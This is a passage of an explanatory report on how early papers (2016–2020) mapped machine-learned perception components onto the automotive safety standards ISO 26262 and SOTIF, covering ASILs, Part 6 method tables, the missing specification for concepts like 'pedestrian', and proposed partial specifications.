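# Early Academic Mappings of Machine Learning onto ISO 26262 and SOTIF, 2016 to 2020

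## What ISO 26262 and SOTIF required when the first papers appeared

Between 2016 and 2020 a small group of engineers and computer scientists asked whether software trained from data can meet the car industry's safety standards. Carmakers wanted such software mainly for driver assistance and automated driving, where a car has to recognise lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. The discussion centred on two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262, published in 2011, deals with harm from malfunctioning electronics and software. ISO/PAS 21448, published in January 2019, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns harm a system can cause without malfunctioning.

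When the first papers appeared, only ISO 26262 was finished, and its drafters had programmed components in mind. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) uses that term for software written in a programming language, whether by a person or a code generator. A learned component, which the paper calls an "ML component", gets its behaviour from a model trained on data.

### From a hazard to a software requirement

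ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, to road vehicles. Compliance is voluntary. The first edition applied to series-production passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg and had ten parts. Part 3, on the concept phase, and Part 6, on software, matter most here.

Work starts with an item, a system that performs a vehicle function such as adaptive cruise control. Engineers list the hazards that its malfunctions could create, combine each hazard with a driving situation, and rate the resulting hazardous events. For example, following another car too closely is a hazard, and it becomes a hazardous event when combined with driving at motorway speed.

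The rating uses three scales, which *Automotive safety and machine learning* (Henriksson, Borg and Englund, 2018) summarised as severity (how much injury), exposure (how often to expect it) and control (how likely someone is to prevent the harm). Together they give the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Anything below A is labelled QM, for quality management, and needs no special safety work. None of the scales measures how often a component fails. Slides from the Volpe Center, a US government transport research body, listed this among the standard's strengths, since IEC 61508 had tied its levels to component failure rates. But the scheme fits machine learning awkwardly, because a learned component has a measured error rate and there is no place to enter it.

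For each hazard, the engineers then write a safety goal, a top-level requirement that inherits the hazard's ASIL. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a report for the US road safety regulator, explains that the strictest ASIL applies when one goal covers several hazards. The engineers refine the goal into functional requirements, which leave the technology open, then into technical requirements, and finally into hardware and software requirements, all of which inherit the ASIL. The one way to lower it is to place the same requirement redundantly on elements that are sufficiently independent of each other, each of which can then carry a lower level. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2011) calls this "ASIL decomposition".

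Part 6 arranges the software work as a V. Down the left arm, developers specify the software safety requirements, design the architecture, and design and implement the individual units. Up the right arm, they test the units, integrate and test them together, and verify the whole software against its safety requirements. Koopman (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, explained that the V pairs every kind of test with a design document that states what the test has to check. Components trained from examples run into difficulty here, because without such a document there is nothing to test them against.

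In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) summarised the reasoning behind Part 6 as the principle that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. The developer assembles a safety case and does not have to count the remaining bugs. The safety case is a documented argument that runs from the hazards through the safety goals and requirements to the verification and test results, so that an assessor can trace any piece of software back to the harm it must not cause.

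### How to read a method table

Part 6 defines "enough rigour" in tables of methods. Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods in them, compared with 75 in the 2017 paper. Some methods, such as coding guidelines, are meant to prevent faults. Verification and testing methods find faults, and fault-tolerance methods keep remaining faults from causing failures.

The table on error handling in the software architecture is short enough to show whole. Salay and colleagues used it as their own example.

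| | Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
| 1b | Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| 1c | Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| 1d | Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

Two plus signs mean "highly recommended", one means "recommended", and "o" means that the standard makes no recommendation for or against the method. Graceful degradation, where the software keeps running with reduced function after an error, is recommended at ASIL A and B and highly recommended at C and D. The standard makes no recommendation on independent parallel redundancy, where separate implementations of the same function run side by side, below ASIL C.

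Salay and colleagues slightly overstate what the last column requires when they say that an ASIL D item "would also require" parallel redundancy. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2011) has different rules for table rows labelled with a plain number and rows labelled with a number and a letter. Where the rows run 1, 2, 3, developers must apply every method as recommended for their ASIL, or give a rationale for using something else. Where they run 1a, 1b, 1c, the methods are alternatives. Developers choose an appropriate combination, should prefer the more highly recommended methods, may include methods from outside the table, and must justify the selection. An ASIL D team that left out parallel redundancy would have to give its assessor a good reason, but it would not automatically be in breach of the standard.

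More generally, a company can also claim compliance without meeting a particular requirement if it has planned how to tailor its safety activities and shown that the requirement does not apply, or if an assessment has covered its rationale for not complying. So a method that makes no sense for a learned component does not by itself rule the component out. But the developer has to justify the omission, and ISO 26262 gave no guidance on what a good argument would look like for a trained model.

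### What ISO 26262 counted as a hazard

Under ISO 26262, a hazard was anything that could lead to harm because the item showed "malfunctioning behaviour". Harm meant physical injury or damage to people's health. A note to the definition of hazard restricts it to ISO 26262 and gives "potential source of harm" as a more general definition. The scope statement also excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when it works as built, and includes adaptive cruise control as an example.

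Becker and colleagues described a case that falls outside ISO 26262. A car is driving itself on a highway in good weather, within the conditions it was designed for, when it meets glare that its front camera cannot handle. If the car leaves its lane, people may die. But the camera has not broken and the software has no bug, so the standard's hazard analysis has no malfunction to start from.

The boundary between ISO 26262 and SOTIF is not sharp. ISO 26262's vocabulary defines a failure as the end of an element's ability to perform a function as required, and it adds that an incorrect specification is a source of failure. Harm from a wrong specification therefore arguably falls under ISO 26262. When a component has no complete specification, it is hard to say whether its mistakes fall under ISO 26262 or SOTIF.

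### SOTIF before and after January 2019

The group behind ISO 26262 took up the omitted hazards itself. *AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262* (Yoshida, 2019) reported that the group wanted to avoid unreasonable risk from driver assistance and autonomous vehicles even when no hardware or software malfunctioned. Kurt Shuler, a vice president at the chip-technology company Arteris, told Yoshida that the decision to create a separate standard was a "close vote" and that sceptics had questioned the need for one.

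SOTIF was still under development when Salay and colleagues cited it in 2017, and Salay and Czarnecki still described it that way in August 2018. ISO published it in January 2019 as a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of document that ISO can issue ahead of a full standard. The full standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, followed in 2022, and ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in 2024.

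The first version of SOTIF, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), gave guidance for functions that depend on a correct picture of the surroundings, built from complex sensors and algorithms. It listed emergency braking and driver assistance at automation levels 1 and 2, where the car helps with steering or speed and a human driver remains responsible. Developers could consider it for higher levels, though additional measures might be necessary. It covered hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, such as a sensor or algorithm that performs too poorly for the situation, or by misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops paying attention. It excluded deliberate tampering.

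ISO/PAS 21448 covers machine learning only briefly. Its introduction mentions functions that use machine learning under one example of a limitation, a function's inability to comprehend the situation correctly. An informative annex, which contains no requirements, discusses the implications of off-line training. A table in the introduction divides the causes of harm between standards, with failures of electronics under ISO 26262, performance limitations under ISO/PAS 21448, and foreseeable misuse and the influence of the car's surroundings under both.

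The method focuses on triggering events, which are circumstances, such as the glare, that expose a weakness in the system. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether the system handles them safely. They search for unknown dangerous scenarios through analysis, simulation and road tests, then change the design or restrict its use until the known dangerous ones become safe. The industry experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed agreed that the unknown dangerous scenarios are unlikely ever to disappear completely. The tolerable level of remaining risk was still undecided. An ISO expert presented the work to a United Nations working party on vehicle regulation at its session of 28 January to 1 February 2019, with slides titled *Safety of The Intended Functionality (SOTIF)* (2019). The members discussed the remaining risk and how to define a minimum acceptable level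 of safety.

The new document left a large gap for anyone building a learned component. Salay and Czarnecki pointed out in 2018 that the SOTIF work addressed performance limits in the hazard analysis, the safety concept and vehicle-level testing, but had no counterpart to the software requirements in Part 6 of ISO 26262. The papers therefore do most of their detailed mapping to Part 6, even where the underlying concern belongs to SOTIF.

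### How a model learns, and why it makes mistakes

The papers mostly concern supervised learning. Developers collect examples, say camera images, and people label each one: pedestrian or no pedestrian. The model is a function $f_\theta$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$, called parameters or weights. In a neural network, the kind of model that most of the papers have in view, there can be millions of them. A loss $L$ measures how far the model's answer for an image $x_i$ is from the label $y_i$, and training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the $n$ training examples small:

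$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Nobody can compute the loss that matters on the road, which is the expected loss over all the images the car might ever encounter. A model can bring its average training loss close to zero by learning accidental details of its examples, which is called overfitting, and then do badly on new images.

Developers therefore divide their data. They fit the weights on a training set, use a validation set to compare versions of the model and to notice overfitting, and keep a test set aside for a final estimate of the error rate. (Car engineers use "validation" for something else, the check that the finished vehicle achieves its safety goals. The clash causes real confusion between the two professions.)

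If a pedestrian detector gets 100 of 10,000 test images wrong, its estimated error rate is 1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 percent. This estimate is valid only if the test images are a representative sample of what the car will see. A larger test sample narrows the interval but doesn't correct for an unrepresentative one. The error rate rarely falls to zero, since some images are ambiguous, some labels are wrong, and the training data never cover everything.

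Salay and colleagues identified four properties of such models that bear on safety. They called the first non-transparency. A person can follow a weather prediction model built from named variables such as temperature and precipitation type, but a neural network stores what it has learned in weights that mean little to a reader, so an assessor struggles to gain confidence that it works as intended. The second property is the error rate. Designers must assume that the component will sometimes fail, and even a perfect estimate of the long-run rate does not determine how many errors will occur over a finite stretch of driving. Programmed software has bugs too, as Salay and Czarnecki granted a year later, but the developers of a learned component know about its errors in advance and release it anyway.

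Dependence on training data comes third. The data are always incomplete and may be unrepresentative, and the situations that matter most for safety are often rare. Instability comes last. Training can reach many different solutions, so retraining, even on the same data, may produce a model with a quite different internal structure. That makes debugging hard and can void parts of an earlier safety assessment. Henriksson and colleagues used "instability" mainly to mean that a small change to the input produces a different prediction. A model can have either defect without the other, and the two need different remedies.

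### The papers in order of date

The papers built on some earlier work, notably a 2012 conference paper in which Spanfelner and colleagues assessed ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems. The main ones, with the question each took up, are these:

- January 2016: Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, asked what "safety" means for machine learning. A follow-up that October, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), took the question through physical systems, decision-making and data products.
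- April 2016: Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, asked how to test a fully autonomous vehicle. Their slides put it as "What breaks when mapping full autonomy to safety V model?"
- September 2017: Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki asked which areas of ISO 26262 machine learning affects, and how to adapt them. The paper came out through SAE International, the vehicle engineers' association, in 2018.
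- 2017: Burton and colleagues asked what kind of safety case an automated driving system with learned components needs.
- May 2018: Henriksson, Borg and Englund asked two functional safety experts how to adapt the Part 6 methods that do not fit as they stand.
- August 2018: Salay and Czarnecki went through every software process requirement in Part 6, asking whether it applies to supervised learning and what to add where it does not.
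- 2018: Gauerhof and colleagues asked how to structure the validation targets for a learned driving function.
- 2019: Borg and colleagues asked what methods existed for verifying and validating machine learning, and what practitioners in the car industry found hard.
- 2020: Radlak and colleagues asked how a company should organise machine learning development under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448 together.
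- 2020: Willers and colleagues asked which safety concerns deep learning raises in perception, and what could mitigate them.

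## Why a training set is not a specification

In *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues (2012) explained why sample data cannot replace the design documents that the V model tests software against. They were engineers at the testing company TÜV SÜD and the car supplier Bosch, writing the year after the standard came out. Their subject was driver assistance in general, and machine learning was only one of the techniques they considered. The later papers on learned components adopted their argument.

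### How the chain from safety goal to software breaks

Spanfelner and colleagues used the word "model" in two senses. One is the system model, which describes the system itself as a mapping $f: I \to O$ from inputs to outputs. It can be a sentence of ordinary text or a fully formal description. The safety goals are at the top of a stack of system models, and each lower model adds detail, such as the architecture or the choice of algorithm.

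A deductive model is the knowledge engineers use to get from one system model to the next. One of the paper's safety goals is that the car must prevent unintended activation of the emergency brake. Engineers can't test this until they define "unintended", so they might refine it into a requirement that the brake must not activate when the system detects no obstacle. This step assumes that "unintended" braking means braking without an obstacle. The next step also requires an assumption about what an obstacle looks like to the sensor.

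If the deductive model covers every input and gives one answer for each, verification works as intended in ISO 26262, with engineers showing that each level meets the requirements of the level above. They still have to assume that the deductive model itself is correct.

Airbag designers model an accident as a certain acceleration in a certain direction. In a case that Germany's Federal Court decided in June 2009, a pothole produced the same acceleration, the airbag fired, and an accident followed. Spanfelner and colleagues called such a model oversimplified because it lumps together situations that the system needs to tell apart. They did not think this made airbags unacceptable, because the model is known in advance, the ambiguous range of accelerations is small, and designers can allow for the ambiguity when they set the trigger threshold.

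Object recognition has a different problem, which the paper called underspecification. Engineers know that some relation holds between camera images and kinds of object, but they have only examples of it. They choose a general family of functions and tune its parameters until the results on the examples are good. The paper illustrated the danger with samples from a sine curve. An engineer who fits a straight line may get adequate results on the samples, but no setting of the parameters will turn a line into a sine. Engineers can study an oversimplified model before they build anything, but they complete an underspecified one only during development, when much of the software already exists. They therefore can't judge its effect on the specification in advance, "even not theoretically".

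The result is the specification gap between the safety goals, which concern this particular car and its hazards, and the software requirements, which describe a general-purpose learner that would suit many other classification problems equally well. Only the sample data connect the two. Even thousands of hours of labelled driving video cover a very small part of the situations a car can encounter, and the right output for the rest is not specified.

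The gap also weakens the testing side of the V. Unit and integration tests can show that the developers implemented the general-purpose model and its training algorithm correctly. Code coverage criteria would require tests of every neuron in a network, and Spanfelner and colleagues agreed that someone must check that neurons work as designed. But testing untrained neurons provides no evidence that the car will brake for the right things. Software that handles all the examples correctly has met its requirements, even if it violates the safety goal on a new image. Only validation against the safety goals, at the top of the V, can reveal such a violation.

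Spanfelner and colleagues proposed a statistical solution. Developers would identify the factors that degrade recognition, test combinations of them, and measure how often the system reports an object that isn't there. They would then estimate how often the car would violate a safety goal and compare that with an accepted rate. ISO 26262 required such figures only for random hardware failures. Spanfelner and colleagues wanted the standard's second edition to cover insufficient models too. They argued that if it excluded them, it would also have to exclude airbags and stability control to be consistent.

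### From driver assistance to "pedestrian"

Salay and colleagues applied the argument to learned components in 2017. ISO 26262 assumes a complete specification at each level, but a training set is inherently incomplete. They added that training does not count as verification, because a trained model is "correct by construction" on its training examples, up to the limits of the model and the algorithm. Its success on those examples is therefore not independent evidence of safety.

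These researchers thought that some aspects of a learned component could be specified. "Identify pedestrians" is abstract, but it is complete as a high-level requirement, and engineers can trace it to a hazard. Developers can also write data set requirements and check their data against them. But they have no statement of which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian.

In their 2017 paper, Salay and colleagues suspected that nobody will ever be able to write a complete specification for perception. Spanfelner and colleagues had already pointed to the number of objects and combinations of features it would have to cover. Salay and colleagues added an argument from psychology. A car has to perceive human categories, and there is evidence that rules can only partly define these categories and that examples are needed as well. If so, more engineering effort would not produce a complete specification.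 They concluded that perception may require machine learning, and recommended that ISO 26262 keep the demand for a complete specification where a function allows one and relax it elsewhere.

The psychological evidence concerns how people sort things into categories, and it does not fully support calling such functions "unspecifiable in principle". The authors wrote only that they "may be" so. A safety requirement can use a cruder category than the everyday concept of a pedestrian, as long as that category protects the same people.

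### Requirement 6.4.1ML

A year later, Salay and Czarnecki listed the lack of a specification as the first of two obstacles (O1) to assuring learned components. By their scoring, it rules out about half of the verification and testing methods in Part 6. They also wrote that a specification applies to a potentially infinite set of cases, including ones nobody has collected, while a training set covers only the examples in it.

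To remedy this, they amended requirement 6.4.1 of Part 6, which obliges developers to write software safety requirements for every software function whose failure could violate a technical safety requirement. The amended version, 6.4.1ML, keeps this duty but divides the requirements into two parts that must together fulfil it. One is the "strongest partial behavioural specification" that developers can define, and the other is a set of data set requirements for the training, validation and test data. The duty applies only to outputs that matter for safety. If a detector draws boxes around objects and names them, but only the boxes are safety-critical, the naming doesn't need the same rigour.

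A partial specification is a formal constraint that every input and output of the component must satisfy. Its basic form is a precondition and a postcondition. For a component $F$ that maps inputs $\mathcal{I}$ to outputs, and a specification $S$:

$$\forall I \in \mathcal{I}:\quad I \models pre_S \;\Rightarrow\; (I, F(I)) \models post_S$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". Whenever an input meets the precondition, the input and its output together must meet the postcondition. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, and a partial one allows at least one. The "strongest" partial specification leaves the least to be determined by learning.

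For a component that answers yes or no, the constraint can take the form of a sufficient condition and a necessary condition:

$$I \models C_{suf} \Rightarrow F(I) = \text{yes} \qquad\qquad F(I) = \text{yes} \Rightarrow I \models C_{nec}$$

Salay and Czarnecki gave a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for a pedestrian detector. The necessary condition is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, so the detector must reject anything taller. (The 2017 paper put the limit at 9 feet.) The sufficient condition is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected and standing, so the detector must accept anything that fits. This second condition is not necessary, because people in wheelchairs, people missing an arm and people whose heads are hidden behind something are also pedestrians.

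The two conditions leave many cases undecided. A wheelchair user, a half-hidden person, a dog and a litter bin are all under 8 feet tall, and none fits the description of a standing body, so the partial specification permits either answer for each. Developers must again rely on the training data for these undecided cases, which include many of the ones that matter most for pedestrian detection.

Salay and Czarnecki acknowledged that both conditions also hold only "with high likelihood", but the formulas do not include that qualification. A shop mannequin, for example, has all the listed parts and stands upright but is not a pedestrian. They suggested excluding mannequins with a further type of constraint, based on context, such as that a pedestrian cannot be in a store window. They also allowed probabilistic constraints, such as a known distribution of pedestrians' heights, and patterns,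 such as an outline that any pedestrian must fit into.

The other main tool describes how the output should respond when the input changes. An equivariant is a pair of functions, $g$ on inputs and $g'$ on outputs, such that

$$\forall I \in \mathcal{I}:\quad F(g(I)) = g'(F(I))$$

For example, if $F$ lowers the resolution of an image, then rotating the input by 90° rotates the output by 90°. When the output should stay the same, $g'$ is the identity, which gives the invariant $F(g(I)) = F(I)$. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian if the image shifts by a pixel, snow falls, or the light fades.

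Taken literally, the invariant for shifting is too strong, because only a detector that gives every image the same answer can satisfy it. Suppose an image is 1,000 pixels wide and each shift moves its content one pixel to the right, leaving a blank column on the left. If no single shift may change the answer, then a thousand shifts may not change it either, and by then every image is blank. Developers can fix this by adding a precondition that the pedestrian stays in view, but to check it they need to know where the pedestrian is. The invariant for snow has the same defect, since enough snow will hide any pedestrian.

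Developers can still use partial specifications to generate more training examples, choose a type of model that handles shifts well, penalise violations during training, verify the trained model and monitor its output on the road.

### The grounding problem

Salay and Czarnecki also wrote their sufficient condition in first-order logic. With the body parts numbered $x_1$ to $x_6$, it requires that the image show an object with parts such that

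$$\begin{aligned} & Head(x_6) \land Torso(x_5) \land Leg(x_1) \land Leg(x_2) \land Arm(x_3) \land Arm(x_4) \\ & \land Connected(x_1, \dots, x_5), \qquad x_1 \neq x_2,\quad x_3 \neq x_4 \end{aligned}$$

In words, the object contains two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head, and the parts are connected. Unlike the English version, the formula omits standing and leaves the head out of the list of connected parts, but both omissions are easy to correct.

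Salay and Czarnecki raised a harder problem themselves. The software receives an array of pixels. To check whether the array satisfies the formula, it needs a test for each of the four concepts that define "pedestrian", such as "leg" and "arm", and these are as hard to specify as "pedestrian" itself. They called this a grounding problem, after a related question in cognitive science about how symbols get their meaning.

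The problem is milder for the 8-foot rule. A camera doesn't record height in feet, so the software must first find the object's edges and estimate its distance. Sensors that measure distance directly make this easier, so a rule about physical size is much closer to something a machine can check than a rule about limbs.

Salay and Czarnecki replied that engineers should choose a specification language that suits the input. Their example was the Deformable Part Model, an established technique for detecting pedestrians, which represents the body as a wire frame of movable parts that software can match against an image. Developers train a Deformable Part Model partly from examples, starting from a rough initial model, but Salay and Czarnecki still counted it as a specification because a person can look at the frame and see what it represents. They wanted any specification to cover a large set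 of instances, have a formally defined meaning, let a person understand its limits, and allow automated queries.

This makes the specification easier to inspect, but if part of it comes from examples, someone still has to show that it holds for images outside those examples.

### Does ordinary perception software escape?

Spanfelner and colleagues' examples suggest that the problem of underspecified models is not specific to machine learning, which they described as one of several ways to complete such a model. Their longest example is an emergency brake that relies on radar and needs no learning. Its engineers decide which patterns of radar reflections count as a vehicle. A Coke can or a gully cover can produce such a pattern, for instance if the sensor does not capture height, and the car then brakes unnecessarily. A better sensor would deal with cans, but the general problem would remain.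 For example, test engineers use dummy cars that are designed to look like real vehicles to the sensor but do no damage when hit.

The lack of a complete specification therefore comes from the task. A team that programmed a pedestrian detector by hand would also lack one. Engineers who train a network to reproduce a known formula do have a complete specification, because they can check any output against the formula.

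This is a problem for another of Salay and Czarnecki's proposals, that developers should use a programmed component wherever they can specify a safety requirement completely. They contrasted "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", which nobody can specify completely, with "detect obstacles within 10 meters", which they thought engineers could specify precisely and program with radar, lidar (laser ranging) and signal processing. But the radar brake is roughly this kind of system, and it misidentifies gully covers as cars. "Obstacle" is easier to specify than "pedestrian", but it still needs a deductive model, which can be wrong.

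Learning does make validation harder in one respect. Spanfelner and colleagues considered an algorithm that separates cars from other objects by size and trajectory. Engineers who wrote that rule themselves can check whether size and trajectory identify cars, and they can also run the finished software on a large amount of real data and count the errors. A neural network has no written rule to check, so unless someone can extract one, engineers can only count errors.

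Some later writers treated the data as the specification. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) started from Merriam-Webster's definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", and suggested that the specification might say "person" to reflect what its writers meant. It argued that data may sometimes be the only way to specify the intended function, and that the data set must then be correct, complete and consistent like any other specification. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) called training data an "implicit specification" and conceded that it lacks mathematical precision. Neither paper overcomes the 2018 objection. A representative data set lets developers estimate an average error rate, but it doesn't determine the right answer for any image outside it.

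### Attempts to write the missing requirement

Most later work has given up on a complete definition and tried to make parts of the requirement precise. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) separates what the system should perceive from how well it should do so. A concept specification lists the states to perceive, such as a pedestrian's pose and activity, and the conditions that affect perception, such as lighting and clothing. A performance specification sets detection ranges and limits on uncertainty and timing for each scenario.

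Performance is the easier part of a specification to put into numbers. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives an example requirement that every box the model draws be at most 10 percent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Engineers can test this once someone has marked the pedestrians. The requirement is weak on its own, because a detector that draws no boxes would pass. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) includes an aviation requirement that a system detect a runway incursion with a probability above 0.99. The probability is exact, but the requirement doesn't define what an incursion looks like to the sensors.

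Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, took the invariants further. They asked how far an image can change before people stop recognising what is in it, and tested this on about 2,000 people with images of cars and eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and brightness. They measured each change with a score, $\Delta_v$, that is 0 when the change is invisible or improves the image and rises as the visible quality falls. The experiments gave a limit $t$ for each kind of change, and the model's performance $m$ must not drop within it:

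$$m(f, f^*, P_{T,t}) \;\ge\; m(f, f^*, P_X)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $f^*$ gives the correct labels, $P_X$ is the distribution of original images, and $P_{T,t}$ is the distribution of changed images with $\Delta_v \le t$. For frost, the limit $t$ was 0.84. The requirement stops where human recognition starts to suffer, so the absurd case of the blank image no longer arises. The method revealed weaknesses in existing image classifiers that other methods had missed. But it compares averages, so it guarantees nothing about a particular image. A model that misses a third of the cars in clear images can still pass if it also misses a third of them in frost.

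Other researchers have tried to solve the grounding problem by adding more learned models. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) let engineers write logical rules about human concepts, for example that whenever a classifier reports a truck, the image should show "wheels" more strongly than "ears". CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, measures how strongly the image shows each concept. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define a concept by reference images. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a new image counts as an instance of the concept if its numbers are close enough to those of a reference. In one example, a robot gripper should not be holding an object. The distances over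 four steps are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The monitor reports a violation at the fourth step, when the distance exceeds the threshold of 0.409 and the gripper has grasped the object.

Both systems let engineers check a formula about "wheels" or "grasped" against pixels, but the check is only as reliable as the second model, which also learned its concepts from examples. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that closeness in the network's numbers may not match the distinction the engineer had in mind. Their procedure for setting the threshold offers a statistical guarantee only if the images in operation follow the same distribution as the calibration images.

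In industry, much of the definition of a pedestrian is in the instructions for the people who label images. Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, wrote such rules for a simplified emergency braking project. A pedestrian is "any live person on foot", including someone pushing a bicycle or scooter. Annotators ignore reflections in shop windows. If a pedestrian's lower half is hidden, they draw the box around the whole estimated body, down to the feet, because the software that predicts the person's path needs the point of contact with the ground. Wheelchair users count as riders, with an extra label for their lower speed, although Salay and Czarnecki had used the wheelchair user as an example of a pedestrian. Each choice suits its purpose, so part of the definition is up to the engineers.

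Written annotation rules work because annotators already know what a person looks like, but annotators still disagree. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports, from 19 interviews at six companies and four research organisations, uncertainty about whether a construction worker is a pedestrian. One quality expert with 18 years' experience said that "it's impossible to define unambiguous annotation requirements", because images are ambiguous. The rules also apply only to the annotators, and nothing ensures that the trained model will follow them on a new image.

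Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, start from failures instead. They use a classic formula of requirements engineering, $D, S \models R$. It means that under assumptions $D$ about the world, a system that meets specification $S$ satisfies requirements $R$. They note that $S$ is often underspecified for a learned component, so they search a driving simulator for scenes in which the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. The failures they found involved small children, people crossing from left to right, and bad weather. After each failure, the engineers can change the system, refine the requirement, or narrow the assumptions, for instance by excluding extreme fog. Because the simulator places the pedestrians, nobody has to define a pedestrian in pixels. The paper does not claim to find every failure. An assessor would want to check any narrowed assumptions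 closely, since a team could dismiss almost any failure by declaring its conditions out of scope.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes getting from a goal such as classifying objects to a pixel-level specification as a major issue that is still open. It also argues that both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 (SOTIF) presuppose exhaustive requirements. That claim fits ISO 26262 better, because SOTIF explicitly covers harm from an inadequate specification.

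In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) found that practitioners in the car industry struggled to specify perception in advance and often relied instead on scenarios and descriptions of the conditions in which the system should operate. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners and researchers and found that documented requirements stop matching what the system does as teams retrain and update their models. Developers would likewise have to maintain a partial specification of the kind Salay and Czarnecki proposed, checking it each time they retrain the model.

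## Which Part 6 software requirements fail for learned components

Part 6 fits learned components badly, and not only because the specification is missing. Many of its methods also assume that the software consists of statements in a programming language or that a person can read it. Salay and colleagues counted the affected methods in 2017, and Salay and Czarnecki worked through the requirements clause by clause in 2018.

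### How many methods still apply

Salay and colleagues counted 75 techniques in the method tables. Of these, 34 concern software units (the individual components of a program) and 41 concern the architecture and the integrated software. They assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside units and would program the connections between them, so they charted their results for the 34 unit-level techniques.

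They sorted the Part 6 techniques into three groups. Most of those that apply directly are black-box techniques, which concern only a component's inputs and outputs. One example is choosing test inputs at the edges of the permitted range. Fault injection also applies directly, because engineers can break links in a network or change its weights at random and observe the effect. Other techniques need adapting. One is the walk-through, a peer review in which the designer takes colleagues through the design so that they can spot problems (Johannessen, *Functional Safety of Automotive Software*, 2017). Colleagues can't do that with a list of weights. The rest don't apply at all. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several things has no equivalent in a trained model.

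About 40 percent of the 34 techniques (13 or 14) fell into this last group, and the share was similar for every degree of recommendation. This figure covers only the trained model. The program that carries out the network's calculations is ordinary code, so the rules about variables and recursion apply to it in full. Similarly, Salay and colleagues wrote that if a neuron in a finished network randomly changes its connections, the fault is a conventional one in the software that runs the network.

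The 2018 report counts 83 methods, eight more than the 2017 paper, and neither publication explains the difference. The longer list includes eight topics for coding guidelines, such as strong typing and naming conventions. Without them, the report has 75 methods in total and 34 for software units, matching the 2017 counts, so these topics account for the difference. None of them applies directly to a trained model. If the 2017 paper had included them among its unit-level techniques, the share that doesn't apply would have risen from 40 percent to about half.

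Many of the directly applicable techniques are highly recommended, which sounds reassuring. But Salay and colleagues found that this was mostly so at the lower ASILs, where less is at stake. They gave no reason for the pattern. The degrees of recommendation suggest a partial one. Parasoft's *How to Satisfy ISO 26262 ASIL Requirements*, a white paper from a maker of testing tools, lists most of the degrees in the standard's second edition (2018), and Rapita Systems, another toolmaker, supplies the one for interface tests. Together they give these numbers of highly recommended methods:

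| | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design principles for source code (10 in all) | 4 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Unit tests and ways of deriving them, without back-to-back comparison (8 in all) | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Unlike the design principles, the tests in the second row work for learned components largely unchanged. From ASIL A to ASIL C, the number of highly recommended design principles grows faster than the number of highly recommended tests. Control-flow and data-flow analysis, which also target code, become highly recommended at ASIL C. AbsInt, a vendor of analysis software, reports the same change for both analyses at the architectural level. The usable share of the highly recommended methods therefore shrinks, although every usable test stays highly recommended. This can't be the whole explanation, because the usable share rises again at ASIL D.

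### The verdicts clause by clause

Salay and Czarnecki discussed only the requirements that need special treatment for supervised learning. Clause 6.4.1 became the 6.4.1ML described above, and they judged the fault-tolerance clauses, 7.4.14 and 7.4.15, applicable. Their verdicts on languages, unit design and unit testing were these:

| Clause | What it requires | Does it hold for a learned component? | What they proposed |
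|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4.6 | A language with an unambiguous definition, support for real-time software and runtime errors, and support for modularity and abstraction | Mostly not, because nobody writes a trained model in such a language. The platform that runs the model has to handle runtime errors | Prefer types of model with modular, structured parts, which people can understand more easily |
| 5.4.7 | Coding guidelines on eight topics | Not directly, because the topics are meant for programmers | Prefer types of model with low complexity, unambiguous diagrams and naming conventions |
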